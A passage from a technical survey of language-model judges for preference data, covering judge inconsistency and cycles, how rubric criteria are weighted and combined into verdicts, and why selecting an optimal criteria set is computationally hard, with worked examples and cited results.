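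Some of this shared error comes from the labels, since one person's vote may go against what most people prefer. But the panel was also wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers. Independent judges would have that error rate as a panel only if each were wrong about 41% of the time.

### Cycles

Direct comparisons enter the likelihood one pair at a time, so it can be computed even when they form cycles, but cycles are a problem for deriving scores. Gupta and Kumar (2026) measured how common they are in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Four judges compared eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 news articles on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, repeating each comparison three times. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Each article's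 eight summaries form 56 triples, so even at these low rates, between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that low average cycle rates hide serious inconsistency on particular articles. For some judges, though, the share of articles with at least one cycle is close to what the average rate would produce by chance. Llama 3.1 70B had a cycle rate of 0.8% on coherence. Cycles scattered at random at that rate would affect about 36% of articles, and 33% had one. Mistral Small fits their conclusion better. Its rate of 4.1% would affect about 90% of articles if the cycles were scattered at random, but only 50% had one, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles. In its worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, more than the 14 expected from coin tosses.

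They also removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Agreement with the human ranking of the eight summarisation systems then improved for one judge, worsened for another and stayed the same for two. Both changes came from reordering a single pair of systems.

Qian and colleagues found far more cycles with eight open-weight judges of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When these judges compared six replies to the same dialogue on how engaging they were, the average cycle rate was 0.44. With six replies, the rate can't exceed 0.40 if every pair has a single winner, so the count presumably includes contradictions between the two presentation orders.

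Their results also show that inconsistency affects fitted scores. If a judge's probabilities all came from one list of scores, a Bradley–Terry fit to the probabilities would rank the outputs in the same order as a fit to the verdicts alone. For single judges, fitting to the verdicts alone often gave a better ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B judging the coherence of summaries, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.51 using verdicts and 0.45 using probabilities. When all eight judges were pooled, probabilities did better, with an average correlation of 0.49 over four criteria, compared with 0.47 for verdicts.

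### Close pairs and far pairs

Not every inconsistency does the same damage. Let Δ be the gap between two outputs' scores in the Bradley–Terry model. A verdict for the stronger output contributes log σ(Δ) to the log-likelihood, and a verdict for the weaker one contributes log σ(−Δ). Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ, the difference is:

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ

A flipped verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the score gap, so a flip on a pair with a gap of 4 changes it 40 times as much as a flip on a pair with a gap of 0.1. Brocai and Becker argue from this that the usual consistency measures are misleading, because these measures count all flips equally and most flips happen on pairs with small gaps.

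The 200 school texts had scores based on teachers' pairwise choices, so the quarter of pairs with the smallest score gaps could be separated from the quarter with the largest. The middle columns give the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders.

| Judge | Closest quarter | Farthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
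| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-12B gives the best ranking even though it is inconsistent on 43% of close pairs. Gemma-3-4B is inconsistent on nearly all of them, yet its ranking is almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across both collections of texts, the correlation between a judge's consistency and the quality of its ranking was 0.90 on far pairs and 0.25 on close ones, though these figures come from only 12 data points.

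The same study suggests why cycles appear in some experiments and not in others. Brocai and Becker treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, and the share of outright cycles then rounded to zero for every judge. Most of the remaining intransitive triples were ones in which A tied with B, B tied with C, and A beat C. That pattern is reasonable if the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small to judge, but the gap between A and C is not. Gupta and Kumar required judges to pick a winner, so near-ties became verdicts, which can easily form cycles.

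This argument favors likelihood over accuracy if the judge is calibrated, because accuracy penalizes every error equally. Under the likelihood, reversing an annotator's choice changes a pair's contribution by the log-odds that the judge assigned. When people are evenly split on a pair, a calibrated judge gives log-odds near zero, so the reversal hardly matters. If the judge gives that pair 0.98 instead, the reversal changes the contribution by 3.89 nats. The evidence also comes from school texts and essays that vary widely in quality, whereas many training pairs contain two answers from the same model, so a larger share of them may be close.

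### A reliability parameter for each judge

When several judges compare the same outputs, developers can estimate how closely each one follows the scores they share. Qian and colleagues add one positive number τₖ for each judge k:

Pₖ(i ≻ j) = σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τₖ)

The temperature τₖ is the inverse of the multiplier from the first section. It is again fitted without human labels, but to probabilities instead of verdicts. A small τₖ means judge k's probabilities respond strongly to differences in score. Judges with small τₖ had fewer cycles (the correlation between 1/τₖ and freedom from cycles was 0.90 on summaries) and tended to agree better with human scores (0.72). The average rank correlation with humans rose from 0.494 to 0.505 on summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 on dialogue. Both results were slightly better than those from temperatures fitted to human labels.

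The parameter is uninformative with a single judge, because multiplying τ and every score by the same number leaves the predicted log-odds unchanged. It also mixes reliability with confidence. If a judge doubled all its log-odds, its τₖ would halve and it would have more influence on the scores, even though it was right no more often.

Ba and colleagues separate more of these effects. In their model, the log-odds that judge j gives to output A on item i are:

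aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + (effects of presentation order and other conditions) + noise

Here qᵢ is the panel's common preference, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows it, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards A. The fitted model flags doubtful verdicts for human review. Keeping only the safest-looking half of the verdicts cut the panel's error rate from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena and from 23% to 6% on MMLU.

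Both methods measure judges against one another, so a bias that most of the panel shares will look like reliability. If most judges consistently prefer longer answers, the fitted scores will favor length, and a judge without that bias may seem unreliable. Detecting this bias requires labels from outside the panel.

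## How several criteria become one verdict

So far the judge has given one probability per pair, however many criteria it had to apply. When the criteria disagree about a pair, a combination rule determines the verdict. The rule can be a formula that anyone can inspect or the judge's own reading of the whole list of criteria.

### A weighted vote

Suppose the judge considers one criterion at a time. Its vote vₖ on criterion k is +1 if output y does better, −1 if y′ does better, and 0 if they tie or the criterion doesn't apply. Each criterion has a weight wₖ, and the sigmoid turns the weighted sum into a probability:

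P(y ≻ y′ ∣ x) = σ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K)

This is logistic regression with the votes as inputs. It has no constant term, because swapping the outputs reverses every vote and must turn P into 1 − P. The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so fitting them is easy once the votes exist.

In the egg example, take y to be the short answer and y′ the essay:

| Criterion | Vote | Weight | Product |
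|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question asked | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Explains the reasons | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Is short | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The sum is 1.4, so the short answer gets a probability of 0.802 and the pair contributes −0.220 to the log-likelihood. The derivative of that contribution with respect to the kth weight is (1 − P)vₖ, which is 0.198 for the first and third weights and −0.198 for the second. Fitting this pair therefore raises the first and third weights and lowers the second.

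With weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.6, the same votes sum to −0.4 and the essay wins. Many written criteria sets don't include weights, and Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, point out that these sets often leave the winner undetermined. If the weights can be any positive numbers, the criteria determine a winner only when one output is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In a dataset where people compared outputs on four criteria and also chose an overall winner, 78% of pairs met this condition. Among those with a clear overall winner, people preferred the other output overall in only 0.9%. The combination rule therefore mattered for at most about a fifth of the pairs in the dataset, though longer lists of criteria presumably produce more conflicts.

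### When the vote is a Bradley–Terry model

If the judge checks each output separately, let gₖ(y) be 1 when y passes criterion k and 0 when it fails. The vote is then the difference gₖ(y) − gₖ(y′), and the weighted sum splits into two scores:

Σₖ wₖvₖ = s(y) − s(y′),  where s(y) = Σₖ wₖgₖ(y)

This is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores come from the criteria. The short egg answer passes the first and third criteria and scores 2.0. The essay passes only the second and scores 0.6, so the gap is again 1.4.

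Votes from direct comparisons don't generally split this way. Suppose A is shorter than B, B is shorter than C, and brevity is the only criterion, with weight 0.5. All three votes are +1, so each log-odds is 0.5, but Bradley–Terry would require the log-odds for A over C to be 1.0, the sum of the other two. Three equally weighted criteria can produce a cycle even when each one ranks the outputs consistently, as three groups of consistent annotators did in an earlier section.

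Both versions add up the criteria, which people may not do. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two correct answers 90% of the time, but don't care about length when both answers are wrong. A weighted sum has only one weight for brevity, so if the two cases are equally common, the best fit predicts that people choose the shorter answer 70% of the time in both. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some such preferences, every additive model has an error as large as random guessing, up to a constant factor. Fitted weights can also reverse the true importance of two criteria if the sample is unbalanced. These are worst cases. On hotel ratings, a more flexible model cut the avoidable part of the error by as much as 69%, but the improvement was small compared with the noise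 in the ratings.

Weights can also be misleading when the judge gives each criterion a probability of being met instead of a pass or fail. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can then have unequal influence. If the judge gives 0.95 for a pass and 0.05 for a failure on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first counts 4.5 times as much, because its scores differ by 0.9 and the second's by only 0.2.

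### An error bound, and criteria that share mistakes

Suppose criterion k votes for the preferred output with probability aₖ, independently of the other criteria. Each vote then multiplies the odds by aₖ/(1 − aₖ), so the ideal weight is log(aₖ/(1 − aₖ)). A criterion that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.386 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.405, so three of the weaker criteria together have less weight than one of the stronger.

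Criteria are rarely independent, however. "Is short" and "avoids unnecessary detail" will tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Maximum likelihood handles this if there are enough labeled pairs, because it fits the weights jointly and two identical criteria end up sharing one weight. But when each prompt has its own criteria, there are no repeated pairs to fit the weights on. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) approaches this case by bounding the probability of a wrong verdict.

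They assume first that every criterion does better than chance. If Y is the true preference, +1 or −1, the average vote on criterion k is μₖY, with μₖ above zero. For example, a criterion that always votes and is right 70% of the time has μ = 0.4. They also assume that the rest of the vote is noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and that no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise.

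When Y = +1, the weighted sum is Σ wₖμₖ plus noise, so the verdict can be wrong only if the noise is at least as negative as Σ wₖμₖ is positive. With V for the variance of the weighted noise, the usual tail bound gives:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−(Σₖ wₖμₖ)² / (2V))

If K criteria have equal weights, equal μ, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ between every two of them, this becomes:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−nμ²/(2σ²)),  where n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

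The number n is how many independent criteria the K correlated ones are worth. For μ = 0.4 and σ² = 1, the bound is:

| Criteria | Bound at ρ = 0 | Bound at ρ = 0.1 | n at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.48 | 9.2 |

If errors are independent, the bound falls exponentially as criteria are added. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of criteria is equivalent to at most 10 independent ones, and the bound never falls below 0.45. The bound is also loose. Five independent criteria that are each right 70% of the time give a wrong majority in 16% of pairs, while the bound is 67%. It is useful for seeing what makes a set of criteria better, but not for estimating the set's accuracy.

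Shen and colleagues start with criteria that a language model proposes after seeing eight sample answers, and split any criterion that more than two of the answers meet. To keep μ positive without labels, they discard criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. They also remove near-duplicates. The average list grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The last step is weighting the criteria. The weights that minimise the bound are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix, but μ is unknown without labels. The method instead estimates Σ from unlabeled answers and uses weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, called whitened uniform weights. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent, these weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. If all three are equally accurate, the ideal weights are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, so the method only partly corrects the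 double counting. Without labels, it also can't distinguish criteria that share mistakes from criteria that agree because both are right.

The table gives the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, and on PPE, which has about 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena.

| Criteria and weights | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
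| Refined criteria, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined criteria, weights from a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Refined criteria, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the criteria, and the choice of weights adds two or three points. The 42.9% accuracy is worse than chance. Noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, so either some criteria tended to favour the rejected option, which violates the first assumption, or tied scores counted as errors.

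Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and judgments fixed and replaced a language model's importance weights with whitened ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 point with one judge and rose by 0.27 with another. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports gains of up to 5.79% over equal weights when the weights come from a language model comparing the importance of criteria two at a time. These findings are compatible, since equal weights are a weaker baseline than a language model's weights and 5.79% is the best case. They suggest that sensible weights matter somewhat and that the exact method of setting them matters less.

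### A judge that reads the whole list

The alternative is to put all the criteria in one prompt and ask for an overall verdict. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compared the two approaches as training signals for a policy. The explicit version checked each criterion separately and combined the results using fixed weights, such as 1.0 for "essential" criteria and 0.3 for "optional" ones. The implicit version showed the judge the whole list with those labels and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

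The drawback of letting a judge combine the criteria itself is that nobody can see the rule it uses. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers on five criteria and give an overall verdict, then tried to predict each verdict from the five scores. The scores left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning, and about 90% for the same model without it. Adding squares and products of the scores explained only a few more percentage points, so a mildly nonlinear rule can't account for the rest. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, because the scores had only five levels. The models are also old by now.

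To remove noise from the judgments on each criterion, Pan and colleagues told six open-weight judges which response won on each one. They instructed the judges to declare a pair undecided whenever the criteria conflicted, and forbade majority voting. The judges nevertheless picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In all 577 cases where a judge chose the same response in both presentation orders, that response had won on a majority of the criteria.

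Reasoning nearly eliminated this problem. Three judges with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the criteria don't specify. In 400 conflicts where the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

### The same criteria under five rules

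*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of combination rules. It starts from Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues' method for extracting criteria from preference data, and separates three steps: proposing criteria, voting on each criterion for each pair, and combining the votes. The experiments use six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations about social and ethical topics), for a total of 18 configurations.

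Each configuration used 30 selected criteria, which were applied to held-out pairs in five ways. A judge read the list and chose. A majority vote gave each criterion's vote equal weight. A priority rule followed the most accurate criterion that applied. The last two methods, both trained on the votes, were a decision tree and gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small trees. The table also covers refined criteria, described below.

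| Combination rule | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

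The accuracy figures have margins of about two points, or three for the single tree on the original criteria.

With the original criteria, the judge and the majority vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs, and exactly one of them matches the annotator each time. Since the judge is 3.8 points more accurate overall, only the judge is right on 15.2% of all pairs, and only the majority vote is right on 11.4%. The judge therefore matches the annotator in 57% of the disagreements, so it must be adding a little information that the votes lack.

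Selection effects explain part of the judge's advantage. Clifford and colleagues chose the criteria to maximise majority-vote accuracy on the training pairs, where the majority vote reached 69.5% and the judge 66.4%. On new pairs, accuracy fell by 8.8 points for the majority vote and 1.9 for the judge. Many of the original criteria also rarely apply. The ten examples from one list include a preference for responses with "more specific hashtags". When no criterion applies to a pair, a majority vote cannot decide it, but a judge can fall back on its own preferences.

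One might expect a decision tree to do at least as well as a majority vote, since a large enough tree can represent any rule. The difficulty is size. Let the number of criteria d be odd, and suppose every vote is +1 or −1. A leaf, meaning an endpoint of the tree, can safely output +1 only if the path to it has found at least (d + 1)/2 positive votes. With fewer, the remaining votes could all be negative. Each such leaf leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes free, so it covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) voting patterns. Half of all patterns, 2^(d−1), have a positive majority. The tree therefore needs at least:

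2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) leaves

For 29 criteria this is 16,384 leaves, more than the number of training pairs. A priority rule for 29 criteria needs only 59 leaves, even when votes can also be zero. Small trees therefore end up close to priority rules, and with refined criteria the two agreed on 95.5% of pairs. Boosting avoids the problem because a sum of many small trees can approximate a count. Clifford and colleagues did not test logistic regression on the votes, the natural rule for the likelihood objective.

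### One criterion, several readers

Even when the combination rule is fully specified, the verdict depends on the votes, which depend on the judge applying the criteria. Clifford and colleagues gave all six models the same 60 original criteria. Two models agreed on whether a criterion applied to a pair 82.8% of the time. When both judged that it applied, they agreed on which output it favored 72.2% of the time. For repeated runs of a single model, these rates were 87.0% and 80.5%.

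So a model disagrees with itself on nearly a fifth of votes, and changing the model adds about 8 percentage points of disagreement. Some of that increase comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Without it, average agreement between models on the votes is 75.1%. The rest of the increase presumably reflects different readings of the same words.

The same criterion can be read in different ways. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "minimize harm", which could cover only physical harm or emotional and reputational harm as well. A judge model usually lacks the precedents and rules of interpretation that courts use to narrow such choices. In tests on 5,000 real user requests, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling a panel of models how to interpret them each made the panel more consistent.

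A criterion's text may leave out some of what the criterion means to annotators. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that raters of learners' essays grade them against other learners' essays, a convention that a judge can't get from the criterion alone. Judges also respond to features of a rubric's text that carry no meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept each level's description, and the change affected every judge to some degree.

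People differ in the same way. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 comparisons in which each person had rated two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had also chosen an overall winner. A fixed rule picked the response that was at least as good on all three criteria and better on one. The rule contradicted the person's overall choice 0.6% of the time when applied to their own ratings, and 28.8% of the time when applied to the average ratings of three other people. The wording of the criteria was the same in both cases. People may adjust their ratings to fit an overall impression, which would make the first figure too low, but the second still shows how much the result depends on who does the rating.

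### What a high likelihood can show

The objective's P_R depends on the judge J and the combination rule C as well as the criteria set R, so a fuller notation would be P_{R,J,C}. Maximising over R with J and C fixed finds the criteria text that gives the observed choices the highest likelihood under that judge and rule.

The single criterion "prefer the better answer" is an extreme case. It explains nothing, but a judge whose tastes match the annotators' would give it a high likelihood. Even with no criteria, GPT-4o matched 67.1% of human choices on PPE, while the judges in the previous experiment averaged 64.5% with 30 criteria. The models and datasets differ, so this doesn't mean that the criteria did harm, but it shows that we can learn little about them from raw accuracy.

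A better measure is the gain over an empty list, with the same judge and the same rule:

gain(R) = Σᵢ log P_{R,J,C}(yᵢ⁺ ≻ yᵢ⁻ ∣ xᵢ) − Σᵢ log P_{∅,J,C}(yᵢ⁺ ≻ yᵢ⁻ ∣ xᵢ)

Under a weighted vote, the judge's own preferences can affect the verdict only through its votes on the stated criteria. With no criteria, every pair gets a probability of 0.5. If the judge instead reads the whole list and gives a single verdict, its preferences can also affect that verdict directly.

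A large gain would still not identify the annotators' reasons, because different lists of criteria can fit their choices about equally well. On PRISM, Clifford and colleagues compared a list extracted by DeepSeek v3.1 with one from GPT-4o-mini. The first emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, and the second included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow. Their accuracies were 65.7% and 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the accuracies were so close, so it does not show how often different lists fit equally well.

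These faults may come from badly written criteria. Clifford and colleagues tested this with a procedure called ICAI+. It tries each candidate criterion on a small labeled sample, discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has a model rewrite the mediocre ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. Many of the resulting criteria contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". These exceptions put part of the combination rule in the text, where people can read it, instead of leaving it to the judge.

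With refined criteria, the majority vote's accuracy is within one percentage point of the judge's, well inside the margin of error. When the two disagree, the judge is right only about 52% of the time. On this evidence, developers can use the majority vote, a rule they can inspect, instead of the judge with almost no loss of accuracy.

The judge and the majority vote disagree on more than one pair in five, so their similar accuracy does not mean that they use the same rule. Refinement also did little to make different models apply the criteria alike. Their agreement on votes rose only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and their agreement on whether a criterion applies fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, perhaps because criteria with exceptions are harder to apply. A criteria set fitted with one judge may therefore need retesting or refitting before another judge uses it.

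## Why choosing a set of criteria is computationally hard

Once developers have fixed the judge and the combination rule, only the criteria set R is left to choose. The simplest method is to score every possible set on the preference pairs and keep the best one. Xie and colleagues call this intractable because the space of criteria is discrete and combinatorially large. Their explanation combines several difficulties, and some nearly disappear when the combination rule adds up stored votes. The table assumes 100 candidate criteria, a final list of 30, and 500 preference pairs.

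| Difficulty | Stored votes, added up | Judge that reads the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Text has no gradient | The weights have a gradient, the wording has none | Nothing has a gradient |
| There are too many sets | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | The same, and the order of the list also matters |
| Scoring a set takes judge calls | None after the first 50,000 | 500 for every set |
| Criteria interact | Only through overlapping votes | In any way |
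| The pairs are noisy | The best-scoring set is partly lucky | The same |

### No gradient with respect to text

A reward model's weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and the log-likelihood changes smoothly with them. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, finds the derivative for every weight with about as much compute as a few runs of the network, so one training step can adjust billions of weights in a useful direction. Criteria can't be adjusted this way because there is no wording a thousandth of the way from "prefer the shorter answer" to "prefer the longer answer", and scoring one wording doesn't show how to improve it. Developers with access to the judge's weights can differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, but the improved vectors usually don't correspond to any words, so nobody could read the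 resulting criteria.

Some methods instead show a language model a prompt and the resulting mistakes, ask how the prompt should change, and call the reply a textual gradient. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the analogy by labelling wrong answers as correct. A real gradient computed from wrong labels would make the prompt worse. But on science, logic and arithmetic questions, prompts optimised with wrong answers did not score significantly lower than prompts optimised with right ones. Melcer and colleagues think the advice mostly improved general instructions, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely drew on any particular question.

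Their tests could reliably detect only large differences, and preference pairs may behave differently. If the labels say that short answers lose, a language model will presumably suggest the opposite criterion from the one it would suggest if they win. But the result is a reason to treat such advice as a proposal and to measure whether each new wording raises the likelihood. (A later section covers methods that do have a gradient, because they train the weights of a model that writes the criteria.)

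### Counting sets and judge calls

The number of ways to choose 30 criteria from 100 is:

100! / (30! × 70!) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁵

A computer that scored a billion sets per second would need about 930 million years to try them all. Real pools can be larger. On one dataset, *PReMISE* starts with 3,151 raw candidates, merges them into 711 criteria, and selects 20. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 from 711. The method first discards every criterion merged from fewer than ten raw candidates, which leaves 40, but there are still 138 billion ways to choose 20 from those.

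If the judge reads the whole list of criteria, their order can also affect the scores, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found. Each set of 30 criteria can be arranged in 2.7 × 10³² orders.

The usual shortcut is greedy selection. It starts with an empty list, tries adding each remaining candidate, keeps the one that raises the likelihood most, and repeats until the list is full. Choosing 30 criteria from 100 candidates this way means scoring 100 + 99 + … + 71 = 2,565 sets. If each set needs a new judge call for each of 500 pairs, the search takes 1,282,500 calls, or twice as many if each pair is presented in both orders. At the prices from an earlier section, the single-order search would cost about $15,600 with GPT-6 Astra and $56 with JEV, not counting the added cost of longer prompts.

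A rule that adds up votes is much cheaper. The judge votes once on each criterion for each pair, which takes 100 × 500 = 50,000 calls, and the developers store the results. They can then score any set of criteria by arithmetic on the stored votes. The same search costs about $609 with GPT-6 Astra, and trying a different list length or search method requires no more judge calls.

### Hard even when no criterion is ever wrong

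One might hope that the search is hard only because judges are unreliable. To see that it isn't, suppose every criterion either decides a pair correctly or abstains. A pair gets probability 0.9 if at least one criterion on the list decides it, and 0.5 otherwise. If the list R decides u(R) of the N pairs, then:

log-likelihood = u(R) log 0.9 + (N − u(R)) log 0.5 = N log 0.5 + 0.588 u(R)

Maximising the likelihood now means choosing the k criteria that together decide the most pairs. This is the maximum coverage problem, or max k-cover, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. Any maximum coverage problem can be turned into a problem of choosing criteria, with one preference pair for each element and one criterion for each set. A fast method for choosing the best criteria would therefore solve every maximum coverage problem quickly.

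Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, notes that maximum coverage is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time method, including many in scheduling and logic. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so with 100 candidates and 500 pairs, standard optimisation software may well find the exact answer from stored votes, particularly if a few criteria decide most of the pairs.

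Greedy selection can miss the best set even here. Suppose there are 30 pairs about code and 30 about letters. One criterion, "the code runs", decides all the code pairs, and another, "the tone suits the reader", decides all the letter pairs. A third, "is well organised", decides 20 of each. Greedy selection takes the third first because it decides 40 pairs. Adding either of the others then decides only 10 more, for a total of 50, while the first two together decide all 60.

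It can't do arbitrarily badly, though. Let f(R) be the gain in log-likelihood over an empty list, and let F be the largest gain that any k criteria can achieve. At any point in the search, adding all k of the best criteria would bring the gain to at least F. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of the remaining gap, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the gap is at most:

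(1 − 1/k)^k × F ≤ F/e

Greedy selection thus achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible gain. In the example with 500 pairs, an empty list of criteria has a log-likelihood of −346.6. If the best 30 criteria decided every pair, they would raise it to −52.7, and greedy selection would reach at least −159.

The argument relies on diminishing returns. A criterion must never add more to a longer list than it would to a shorter list contained in it. For lists A ⊆ B and a criterion j outside B:

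f(A ∪ {j}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {j}) − f(B)

A function with this property is submodular. Coverage is submodular because a longer list leaves fewer pairs for j to decide. The 63% guarantee holds for any submodular f that is zero for the empty list and never decreases as the list grows. According to *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions* (2018), Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more if it can only evaluate f on particular sets. Feige proved that improving on the guarantee for maximum coverage is NP-hard.

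*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) compares a pool of generated criteria for reviewing legal documents with lists of 58 to 73 criteria that experts had written for the same tasks. A language model decided which generated criteria matched which expert ones. Greedy selection used these matches to choose 60 candidates, which covered 87.6% of the expert criteria, as much as the entire pool and so the best possible result. Without the experts' lists, the researchers ranked candidates by similarity to their five nearest neighbors in the pool, and the top 60 covered only 34.9%. This ranking favors requirements that recur in the pool, even if the selected criteria already include them. Lacking the experts' lists therefore reduced coverage far more than imperfect search did. Preference pairs supply information of this kind, though with more noise than an expert's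 list.

### Two criteria that work only together

Returns don't always diminish. Take 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one. In 50 of them the user asked for brevity and the annotator chose the short answer, while in the other 50 the annotator chose the long one. Consider these two criteria:

| Criteria given to the judge | Probability of the preferred answer | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
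| None | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| "Prefer the longer answer" | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| "Check whether the user asked for brevity" | 0.5 | −69.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | −10.5 |

The first criterion is right on only half the pairs, so fitting the temperature moves all the judge's probabilities to 0.5. A judge that followed it with 0.9 confidence would do worse, with a log-likelihood of −120.4. The second criterion alone doesn't indicate which answer is better. A judge given both criteria can prefer the short answer when the user asked for one and the long answer otherwise.

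Neither criterion improves the log-likelihood alone, but adding either to the other raises it by 58.8, which violates submodularity. Greedy selection adds one criterion at a time, so it has no basis for choosing either first. If the pool also contains two weak criteria that raise the probability of the preferred answer to 0.55 separately and 0.6 together, greedy selection will choose them and end at a log-likelihood of −51.1.

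Trying candidates two at a time would find this combination, but 100 candidates form 4,950 combinations of two, so the first step alone would take nearly 2.5 million judge calls on 500 pairs. The method could still miss three criteria that work only together.

Testing criteria one at a time has the same weakness. *PReMISE* keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies. This test drops criteria such as length and brevity, which the paper says separate many pairs but favor the preferred response only about half the time. Dropping them makes sense if they are useless, but the test can't distinguish a useless criterion from one that is useful only in combination with another.

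### When greedy selection still has a guarantee

Submodularity can fail slightly or completely, and the submodularity ratio measures how badly. For a current list L and a group S of further criteria, it divides the sum of their separate gains by their joint gain:

γ = Σⱼ [f(L ∪ {j}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)],  summing over the criteria j in S

For a submodular function, this ratio is always at least 1. In the brevity example, with L empty, it is 0/58.8 = 0. Let γ be the smallest ratio over all lists L within the greedy selection and all groups S of up to k criteria. Each greedy step closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap, so the final gain is at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain. The guarantee is 63% at γ = 1, 39% at γ = 0.5, and nothing at γ = 0. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no polynomial-time method that can access f only by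 evaluating it can guarantee a larger fraction.

Calculating γ directly would mean checking an enormous number of sets. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2017), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, bound it for models that fit a weight to each selected item. Let l(w) be the log-likelihood as a function of the weights, and define:

f(S) = (maximum of l(w) over weights that are zero outside S) − l(0)

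They assume that l falls below each of its tangents by at least m/2 and at most M/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, where m and M are positive. They call the lower bound restricted strong concavity, "restricted" because it only has to hold for weight vectors with few non-zero entries.

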